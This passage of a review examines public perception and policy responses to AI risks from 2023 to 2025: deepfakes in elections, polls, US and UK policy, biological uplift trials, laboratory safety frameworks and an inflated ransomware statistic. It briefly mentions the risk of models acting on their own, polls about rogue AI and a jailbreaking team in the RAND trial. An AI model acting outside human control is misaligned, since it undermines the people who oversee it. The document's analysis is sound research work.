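*The guarded engagement loop* (2026) also raises the possibility that an average may hide the items people remember. Bad news tends to affect people more than good news, and negative headlines attract more readers, so a few frightening stories could matter more than hundreds of neutral ones. This is plausible in general, but Dutch opinion did not worsen over the year, which weakens the explanation.

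### What Korean commenters took up

In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) examined whether South Korean readers worry about the same risks as the press. They collected 56,468 articles about generative AI from 115 outlets, published between January 2023 and June 2024 on Naver, the country's biggest news portal. They also collected up to ten of the most-liked comments on each article, 68,393 comments in total.

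Most of this material wasn't about danger. The largest topics in the news were business ones, such as cloud computing, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. The largest topic in the comments was short selling, or betting that a share price will fall. One commenter did say ChatGPT brought the film *Terminator* to mind.

Kim and Jung took 22 risks from earlier research and used software to turn each risk's definition into a string of numbers representing its meaning. They did the same for the topics in the articles and comments, then calculated how closely each topic matched each risk. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation, and they treated anything below 0.5 as too weak to mean much. For comparison, they included an earlier ranking of the risks in the South Korean government's guidelines on using AI.

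| Rank | Comments | News articles | Government guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse (0.507) | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Leaks of sensitive information |
| 2 | Industry disruption (0.506) | Misuse (0.558) | Hallucination (false output) |
| 3 | Governance (0.492) | Industry disruption (0.518) | Privacy |
| 4 | Labour market (0.483) | Governance (0.510) | Intellectual property |
| 5 | Leaks of sensitive information (0.482) | Hallucination (0.508) | Bias |

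Cybersecurity ranked first in the press but was not among the commenters' top five, which included jobs, a concern missing from the press's list. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified some risks but did not pass on its own priorities to the public.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. "Misuse" in this list mainly means plagiarism and cheating, so its first place doesn't show that Koreans were worried about criminals. The commenters' five scores are all within 0.025 of each other, and only the top two reach 0.5. When the researchers averaged the scores over all topics instead, cybersecurity came second among the comments. The scores also measure resemblance to a definition rather than worry, and people who comment on news sites don't represent the whole country. The study is still useful evidence against assuming that readers simply adopt the press's list of dangers.

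### Headlines about extinction

Bender, Hanna and other critics of AI "doomers" argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

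Participants saw five headlines with opening paragraphs. Depending on the group, all five were about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. In the third experiment, participants rated all three.

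The extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't fall consistently. In the first experiment, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points.

The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, small enough to be due to chance. Reading about extinction therefore seems unlikely to distract people from immediate harms, or at least any such effect looks small and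 unreliable.

In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups that want the public more engaged with AI, reached a compatible result. They found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern, while campaigns focused on extinction had failed to mobilise people for long.

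Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about one risk don't make people worry less about another, but their experiments couldn't settle the critics' larger complaint that extinction risk displaced other harms from budgets or the news. A survey respondent can be very worried about every risk at once, whereas a legislature has limited hours and a newspaper has limited space on its front page.

### The 2024 elections

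Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, which made them an unusually thorough test of the fear of political deepfakes. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and said that AI was amplifying it. *Don't Panic Yet*, a 2025 review by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, collects other forecasts, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information, so the alarm extended well beyond journalists.

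Some forecasts were hard to get wrong. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024), Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, wrote that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely impact" the vote but that nobody knew by how much. A single fake that changed a few votes would have made his forecast correct.

The best-known count after the elections is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. It reviewed every case in a database that *Wired* magazine had compiled from elections around the world, and found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78. Campaigns had used AI to translate speeches or polish their materials, for instance, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. A Californian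 candidate who had lost his voice typed his remarks and used an AI clone of his voice to read them out.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. This suggests that AI added little to what their makers could already do. One video in the database did use a hired actor. Fakes made without AI were also far more common. In the American election, a media literacy group found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated ones, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

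A few hundred dollars is still far more than the one dollar that the maker of the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire said he paid for the audio. By the 2018 argument about labour costs, such a saving should have produced a flood of false material. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it didn't because the hard part is reaching people, and those most willing to believe false material usually support the side it favours already, so a crude edit is enough. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports a similar judgement from Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, who said that AI hadn't driven either of the big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

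Propagandists also had reasons to avoid deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. The journalists and fact-checkers trying to stop them had expected more deception.

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agreed that the worst predictions had failed but thought it was too early to celebrate. They had tried to build a full archive of AI use in American political communication but ended up with only 71 examples. Political consultants submitted very few. Meta and Google label advertisements that use AI but leave the label out of the data that researchers can download, so research assistants had to check the advertisements one at a time for a small grey line of text. The team especially wanted to cover state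 and local races, where a fake might have more effect because fewer reporters are watching. It found some fakes there, including doctored images from a candidate for governor. A public archive also cannot show what people sent each other in private messages.

Despite these gaps, the counts are strong evidence that the catastrophe people forecast did not happen. A fake that swung a national election would have had to reach a very large audience, and somebody would almost certainly have noticed it. The counts are weak evidence about small local harms, because a fake shared in a few group chats before a county vote could easily be missing from every database.

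Research on persuasion had already given the forecasters reason to doubt their predictions at the time. *Don't Panic Yet* describes a study published in 2023 in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with very small effects on turnout. Conversations with chatbots seem to change minds more than advertisements do, but the experiments paid participants to have them, and a campaign would need another way to get voters talking. Simon and Altay were also sceptical before the elections, so they have an interest in being proved right.

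They also argue that the fuss over AI may distract from more serious threats to democracy, such as the intimidation of election officials. The worry is reasonable, but it has the same form as the claim Hoes and Gilardi tested, and it needs its own evidence.

### Doubting real videos

Warnings about deepfakes may have done some harm. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two survey experiments in which some participants read a general warning before watching political videos. Those who read the warning were more likely to think the videos were fake, even when they were real, and were no better at spotting fakes.

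Even accurate labels don't entirely stop people from mistaking real clips for fakes. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, researchers showed people real and fake clips of President Biden, told them which were which, and later asked them to recall the labels. Participants were right about 93.8 per cent of the fakes but only 84.2 per cent of the real clips. They misremembered real clips as fake more than twice as often as they misremembered fakes as real.

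It is less clear whether deepfakes are especially good at deceiving people. Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made new deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as believable as the same falsehoods in text or audio. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, participants were best at identifying a deepfake of Donald Trump resigning before the election, which 89 per cent got right. They were worse at judging genuine footage that embarrassed their own party, and tended to call it fake.

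Dan's *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025) gives more reason for concern. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially hurt a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes didn't. Fact checks reduced the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes another experiment, in two countries, in which the damage occurred even when viewers knew the video was fake, though most of it had faded within a week. These results are compatible with those of Barari and colleagues, because a video can leave a bad impression without anyone believing it, as sexual deepfakes do.

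General suspicion of video helps people caught on camera, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend". A politician can dismiss a true recording as a deepfake, and the more people have heard about deepfakes, the more plausible the excuse becomes. Supporters who want to disbelieve the footage would be easy to convince. The Gabonese video of 2018 showed that a false accusation of fakery could have serious consequences even before the technology was any good. In The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, which works on authenticating digital records, lists recent American examples of people dismissing real evidence as fake, including genuine videos of a confrontation between Alex Pretti and immigration officers.

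The 2024 warnings were meant to protect voters from fakes that mostly never came, and the experiments suggest that they also led some voters to doubt real events. Nobody has measured the size of this effect outside surveys. A warning about a specific fake, with evidence, would probably cause less of this doubt than a warning that anything might be fake.

### What Americans feared by 2026

By 2026 job loss was the most common worry about AI in most American polls. The most detailed is a YouGov survey of 51,993 people in November and December 2025, published by Anthropic (2026), which makes AI models and so has an interest in the subject. Of the 20 possible harms it listed, only three worried a majority: job loss (64 per cent), people becoming unable to think for themselves (56 per cent) and misinformation (52 per cent). Criminal use and surveillance came next. A rogue AI came last, at 27 per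 cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. These figures count anyone at least "somewhat worried", so they include a good deal of mild concern.

Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* asked voters to answer in their own words rather than choose from a list, which can suggest answers. Job loss still came first, followed by misinformation, deepfakes and the difficulty of telling what is true. The order may have been different slightly earlier or in other places. Deepfakes were the top concern in a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 Californians that Futurism reported.

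Fear of job losses also grew. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. General unease hardly changed. Pew also found that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52 per cent in June 2026, a difference that could be sampling error. If alarming news had been steadily frightening people, this share should have risen further.

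Loss of human control is harder to place among the public's fears. In October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 per cent of 2,140 American adults thought AI was developing too quickly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes loss of control as an increasingly pressing concern.

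Rogue AI ranked last in the late 2025 poll and first in another within a year. Fear of it may have grown, but the two polls can't establish that because their questions differed. Anthropic had asked people what worried them, while respondents to the later poll were asked what the government should treat as important. Someone who thinks a rogue AI unlikely can still want the government to prevent one, just as people who don't worry about nuclear plants still want them to be safe.

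Privacy came up less often as a headline fear, but concern was high whenever pollsters asked about it directly. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 63 per cent of voters said that AI hurt privacy and 56 per cent said it hurt job creation. In the Anthropic survey, privacy and child safety were the only two of eight areas in which a majority wanted the government to play more than a minimal role.

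## Laws and laboratory rules written during the alarm, 2023 to 2025

Alarming stories about AI appeared most weeks between 2023 and 2025, so almost any decision about AI came soon after one. Timing alone is therefore poor evidence that coverage influenced a government or company. The evidence is stronger if officials acted much faster than usual, or if the people who wrote the measure cited the story as a reason. But politicians like to attach a vivid case to something they already wanted, so it also matters whether work had begun before the story broke. If it had, coverage can at most have sped up the measure or changed its contents.

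### The executive order and the film

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and gave federal agencies many tasks, including guidance on labelling AI-generated content. According to Lawfare, the order called for benchmarks with a specific focus on cybersecurity and biosecurity.

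Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, mentioned that Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Within two days, Fortune (2023) reported that the film had "helped inspire" Biden's new AI order. Reed had claimed less, telling Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, that if Biden hadn't been concerned before, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

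The film doesn't pass the test, because it came out in July and Reed was already bringing experts into the White House that spring, according to the profile *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings before anyone drafted the order, including two of the cabinet and two of the president's science advisers. Ronald Reagan asked whether the events of *WarGames* could happen after he watched it, but Biden's staff had been asking such questions for months before this film came out.

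Reed's account points to a better candidate. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Boak and O'Brien report that this led him to prioritise labelling, and that he also wanted to protect older people from calls in a relative's cloned voice. That part of the order came from a demonstration and an existing fraud.

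The testing rules have a different history. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from Senator Ted Cruz complaining that RAND, an American research institute, had an "outsized role" in drafting them. Cruz was hostile to the order, and a RAND spokesperson said it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. But both sides agree that RAND helped, so specialists could influence the White House directly on this part of the order, without relying on the press.

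Three months after President Joe Biden issued the executive order, The White House (2024) reported that agencies had completed the tasks due by then. President Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without Congress because Biden had issued it without Congress. The government's model-testing institute continued under a new name, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026).

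### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had announced it on 7 June, eight days after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers covered the statement heavily, which probably made a summit more attractive politically. It's hard to credit the coverage with much more, because Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, before the statement came out, and his government had already committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models.

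The 28 countries and the European Union that signed the summit's declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. They were acting on a forecast, since they could cite no catastrophe in either. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, argued for a wider view of AI's risks in a speech in London that week. She asked whether explicit deepfakes aren't existential for a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

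### A president's voice on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like Biden's voice, urging them to stay at home. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, adopted a ruling on 2 February that calls using cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. It published the ruling on 8 February, 18 days after the calls, which is unusually fast for a federal regulator.

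The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) also cites the fake Biden call that triggered it, in a footnote, and one commissioner, Geoffrey Starks, described the call at length in his own statement.

The FCC had already opened an inquiry in November 2023, saying that voice cloning appeared to fall under the existing law and asking for comments. On 16 January 2024, five days before the New Hampshire call, twenty-six state attorneys general told the FCC that any AI-generated voice should count as artificial. Nobody who commented disagreed. The FCC would very likely have issued the same ruling without the call, but the call brought it forward, perhaps by months.

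The ruling also did less than many headlines claimed. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, pointed out that calls with AI voices remained legal if callers followed the existing rules, chiefly by getting the recipient's consent. Later that year, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under a different law, for disguising the number that the calls came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

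### Taylor Swift, two schools and the Take It Down Act

Days after the New Hampshire call, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. On 30 January 2024 four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such images sue. The sponsors' summary, published by Senator Dick Durbin, gives the Swift images as an example and cites Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos, which was by then more than four years old. In *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), the Sexual Violence Prevention Association thanks the senators for working with it on the text. Because the bill was introduced so soon after the images spread, some of the drafting probably came before them. The Senate passed the bill that July, but the House didn't.

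The bill that did become law began with incidents in schools, though it is often told as part of the Swift story too. On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, learned from a friend's messages that someone had used AI to make nude images from innocent photographs of her and her friends. Within a day, fakes of nine girls were going round the school, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, learned the same month that classmates had made such images of her. Snapchat refused for nearly a year to remove an image of Berry, according to Fortune (2025), and her mother took the matter to Cruz.

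*Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms* (Chow, 2025) describes how the Take It Down Act became law. Cruz's office drafted the Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Lawmakers put it into a spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed after Elon Musk and Trump opposed it. In 2025 Cruz became chair of the committee that handles such bills. His staff persuaded Meta and Snapchat not to resist, partly by leaving intact the law that protects websites from being sued over what their users post. Melania Trump's support got the bill time on the House floor, and it passed 409 to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

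Publicity mattered, since Berry and Mani spent hours talking to reporters as well as to congressional offices. The Swift images must have made more people aware of the problem. But the sponsors named the girls as the reason, and the girls' cases came more than three months earlier.

The law was also slow to arrive, even though hardly anyone in Congress opposed it. It came 19 months after the Texas case and more than seven years after the Reddit forum where this use of deepfakes started. Twelve organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned the Senate that people could use false complaints to get lawful material removed, and critics doubted that a weakened Federal Trade Commission could enforce the law.

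In both cases officials were responding to a harm with identifiable victims, and they wrote narrow rules against it. The executive order and the Bletchley declaration relied much more on forecasts, and there officials mostly demanded tests and information. That difference was sensible, because a government that doesn't know how big a danger is can use the information whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

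### Biological warnings reach Congress

Biology was the main subject of the forecasts. On 18 July 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills that would direct health officials to assess and prepare for AI-assisted biological and chemical threats (Markey, 2023). The background notes in Budd's *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats* give two studies as the reason: the 2022 paper on toxic molecules, which the notes misdate to 2019, and an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic viruses. According to the notes, the exercise showed that chatbots can help untrained people "develop viruses", but the students had only collected information. There was no comparison group using a search engine, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond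 a search engine.

A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee about a six-month study his company had conducted with biosecurity specialists. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he reported that the models of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years, unless developers added safeguards. He kept the details for private briefings, which avoided an attention hazard but prevented outsiders from checking the claim.

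Amodei remarked that short-term risks such as bias and misinformation were "in the news every day", and asked the senators to look past them to dangers two or three years away. He was therefore arguing against the news's priorities when he raised biological risks, and coverage of those risks, such as Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), followed the hearing. Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for caution, and perhaps from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But Amodei also told the senators that rigorous testing might slow AI development substantially, which he would have been unlikely to volunteer if he were only promoting his company.

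### What the trials of 2024 measured

In January 2024 RAND and OpenAI published trials with comparison groups. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes RAND's trial, in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet plus a different chatbot. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

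Eight specialists marked the plans for biology and for operations, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall "viability" score was the geometric mean of the two marks (the square root of their product), which limits how much a high mark in one area can make up for a low mark in the other. One team got 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

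OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested more people and gave them less time. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked alone for up to five hours on five research tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions.

| Trial | Measure | Change with AI |
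|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, both chatbots | Viability, 1–9 | −0.22 |
| Mouton and colleagues, chatbot A | Viability, 1–9 | +0.12 |
| Mouton and colleagues, chatbot B | Viability, 1–9 | −0.56 |
| OpenAI, biologists | Accuracy, 1–10 | +0.88 |
| OpenAI, students | Accuracy, 1–10 | +0.25 |
| OpenAI, biologists | Completeness, 1–10 | +0.82 |
| OpenAI, students | Completeness, 1–10 | +0.41 |

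None of these differences was statistically significant, but both trials were too small to show that AI made no difference. Mouton and colleagues' published figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so their trial could have missed a real improvement of about 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects.

Critics also objected to OpenAI's statistics. Walsh (2024), reviewing both trials, explains that they objected mainly to a correction that changed which results counted as significant. Researchers who make many comparisons usually set a stricter threshold for each, since some will look significant by chance. With ten comparisons, for instance, a common method cuts the accepted chance of a fluke for each from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is good practice when a false alarm is the worse mistake, but the critics had a point, because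 in a safety test it may be worse to miss a real danger.

The details of the RAND trial are more reassuring than its averages. Chatbot A refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. None of the plans reached a satisfactory score. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots came last and third from last, despite having AI. Another extra team, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, came first, but its marking was more lenient and its result came mainly from reading published research. In 2023, at least, a team's membership affected its result more than access to a chatbot did.

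Neither trial involved laboratory work, where anyone carrying out a plan would face further obstacles. Mouton and colleagues also cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon.

The trials came out after the government had acted. RAND had helped with an executive order that required tests for biological danger, and within three months it published evidence that 2023 models gave attackers no measurable help. This suggests that RAND was not trying to spread alarm.

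### How the laboratories chose what to guard against

The laboratories also acted before these results were available. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if a model has them. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks covered biological and cyber misuse, as well as the risk of models acting on their own.

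Biological misuse suited the frameworks well because the possible harm was enormous, a lack of expert knowledge seemed to be one of the main obstacles to it, and a company could test a model for that knowledge before releasing it. In July 2023 the White House had also got seven companies to promise to test for biological and cyber risks. Invoice fraud and fake nudes were hurting far more people at the time, but they don't appear as categories because the frameworks deal with catastrophes. Companies handle them through usage rules and by closing accounts. So the laboratories' most formal rules followed specialists' forecasts much more than headlines or opinion polls. That doesn't show that work on fraud lost staff or money as a result.

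Persuasion had been closer to the public's worries. OpenAI made it one of four tracked categories in 2023, and in August 2024 GPT-4o, then its main model, scored "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Its new criteria required a tracked risk to be severe, measurable and new, and the harm to be sudden or irreversible. Severe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as its ban on using its models for political campaigning.

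OpenAI didn't cite the quiet elections of 2024 as a reason, though they must have made the decision easier to defend. The criteria are reasonable for a pandemic but awkward for influence on public opinion, which might cause harm gradually without ever crossing a threshold. Google DeepMind did the opposite that September, adding harmful manipulation to its own framework, so specialists clearly hadn't settled the question.

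### The safeguards of 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards it had first outlined in 2023. They included software that scans conversations for help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. In one of its own trials, people planning a simulated biological attack scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as people with only the internet. The groups were small, and again nobody did any laboratory work. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

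The safeguards came 22 months after Amodei had told senators to expect the danger in two or three years. His forecast was accurate about when his company would become worried, but this does not show whether the models could by then fill in "all the missing pieces."

Later studies found large gains from AI on computer-based tasks. Scale Labs reports that non-experts with AI did better than trained experts on several biology benchmarks and consistently beat people who had only internet search. Refusals didn't seem to keep most of the relevant information from the non-experts using AI.

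*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, sets a stricter standard by counting uplift as real only when AI gives beginners the practical skills to carry out a complex procedure competently. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a larger trial of this kind, in which 153 novices did harmless laboratory tasks. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet. Those with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

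Going by these results, the case for Anthropic's safeguards in May 2025 rested on knowledge that beginners mostly couldn't yet use in practice. The safeguards would still have been worth having against someone with laboratory training, whom the trial didn't study. The results apply to the models of mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

### Evidence before rules

Sayash Kapoor, whose count of election deepfakes found little harm, argued in February 2024 with Rishi Bommasani and other colleagues that policy on open models should depend on marginal risk, which is much the same as uplift. They proposed that an analyst describe the threat, assess how bad it already is without the model and how well existing defences cope, and only then look for evidence of what the model adds. The analyst should then consider how hard the added risk is to defend against and how uncertain the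 whole estimate is. When they applied this method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had skipped several steps. A restriction based on such studies could deprive researchers of useful models while attackers could still get the same information from textbooks.

This is a strong objection to the biological bills of July 2023, whose sponsors cited two demonstrations with no baseline. It has less force against the executive order's testing rules, because getting the missing evidence requires testing. The sexual deepfakes easily meet Kapoor's standard, because although teenagers could doctor a photograph before AI, few had the skill or patience to do it to nine classmates.

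The usual reply is that proof may come too late. Amodei told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed doubled every one or two years, and that better algorithms doubled efficiency each year. Multiplying these gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. The Take It Down Act took 19 months with almost no opposition. If Congress starts work on a law only when a trial finds danger, and takes as long, the law will apply to much more capable models than the ones in the trial. But this arithmetic covers only what goes into a model, and whether someone can use the model to do harm also depends on other things, as the novices found in the laboratory.

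Stephen Casper and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years, and that much of the evidence on AI belongs to the companies that governments might regulate. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, researchers from RAND and Johns Hopkins University made the more modest request that governments decide faster which biological risks deserve most attention and how to test for them.

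The best compromise so far has been to write a rule early and apply it only if tests give cause for concern. Anthropic did this with its framework, outlining safeguards in 2023 and imposing them only when its test results became worrying. The weakness of this framework is that the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm, objecting that it lacked an empirical basis. A year later he signed a milder bill, which requires the largest developers to publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state.

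## Disputed statistics and the first documented attacks, 2025

On 11 September 2025, Sivesind reported in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025), on the trade site SecureWorld, that AI had powered 80.83 per cent of recent ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Two months later, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that AI had automated 80 to 90 per cent of a Chinese spying operation. The figures are similar, but there was almost no evidence for the first. The second described a particular operation that one company had observed directly, although outsiders couldn't check the details.

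### How 80.83 per cent of attacks came to involve AI

The ransomware figure comes from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper dated 10 April. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker belonged to a cybersecurity group at MIT's Sloan business school. Their two co-authors worked for the security company Safe Security.

The team counted 2,811 ransomware incidents and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83 per cent, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Once the team decided that a gang used AI, it counted every incident by that gang as AI-driven, whether or not AI had played any part in it. Eight gangs got the label, and their incidents add up to exactly 2,272.

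The 2,811 incidents also seem to come from only ten large gangs in 2024, although the paper describes them as the ransomware recorded in 2023 and 2024. A later table lists ten gangs' incidents by year, and the 2024 figures add up to exactly 2,811.

| Gang | Incidents, 2023 | Incidents, 2024 | Source cited beside the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 1,151 | 815 | US government page on the gang |
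| RansomHub | 117 | 548 | US government page on the gang |
| Akira | 250 | 314 | Web page predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| BlackBasta | 223 | 189 | US government page on the gang |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 346 | 155 | US government page on the gang |
| Cactus | 102 | 93 | Security firm's account of stopping the gang |
| DragonForce | 39 | 84 | Security firm's page on one attack |
| FunkSec | 34 | 74 | Security firm's study of the gang's use of AI |
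| Play | 344 | 340 | No AI label |
| Medusa | 145 | 199 | No AI label |
| **All ten** | 2,751 | 2,811 | |
| **Share with the AI label** | 82.2% | 80.8% | |

The table's heading describes all ten gangs, including Play and Medusa, as "AI Associated", which would have made the figure 100 per cent.

Siegel and colleagues never explain how they decided that a gang used AI. They give only a footnote beside each name, and judging by the titles of the sources cited, only FunkSec's is about AI that the gang was already using. The page cited for Akira was a forecast for 2025, so it isn't evidence of what the gang did in 2024. FunkSec's 74 incidents are 2.6 per cent of the total. This shows how much of the 80.83 per cent depended on the labels, though it isn't a better estimate of AI's share, since it still counts gangs.

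The method also gives 82.2 per cent when applied to the 2023 column, which would mean that AI's role in ransomware shrank slightly even though chatbots were getting much better.

Some of the paper's examples should have made readers doubt it even before they checked the arithmetic. Siegel and colleagues describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks from 2017, as AI-powered. Their list of about 30 criminals and spies who use AI includes CanadianKingpin12, the seller of FraudGPT. Researchers could never show that this seller's products were more than advertisements.

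### From working paper to headline, and back

MIT Sloan promoted the paper in a blog post titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. News sites then repeated the claim more strongly. The paper attributed the incidents to "threat actors utilizing AI", while *MIT Sloan* (Çelebi, 2025) said the attacks themselves "now rely on AI". TechRadar restated the figure in the title *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, and Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) said it might mark a turning point. Sivesind wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and listed the totals for LockBit, RansomHub, Akira and ALPHV, but did not notice that such totals were the only evidence for it.

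Reporters weren't solely to blame for this. Siegel and colleagues had written that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" in their own summary, which most people read.

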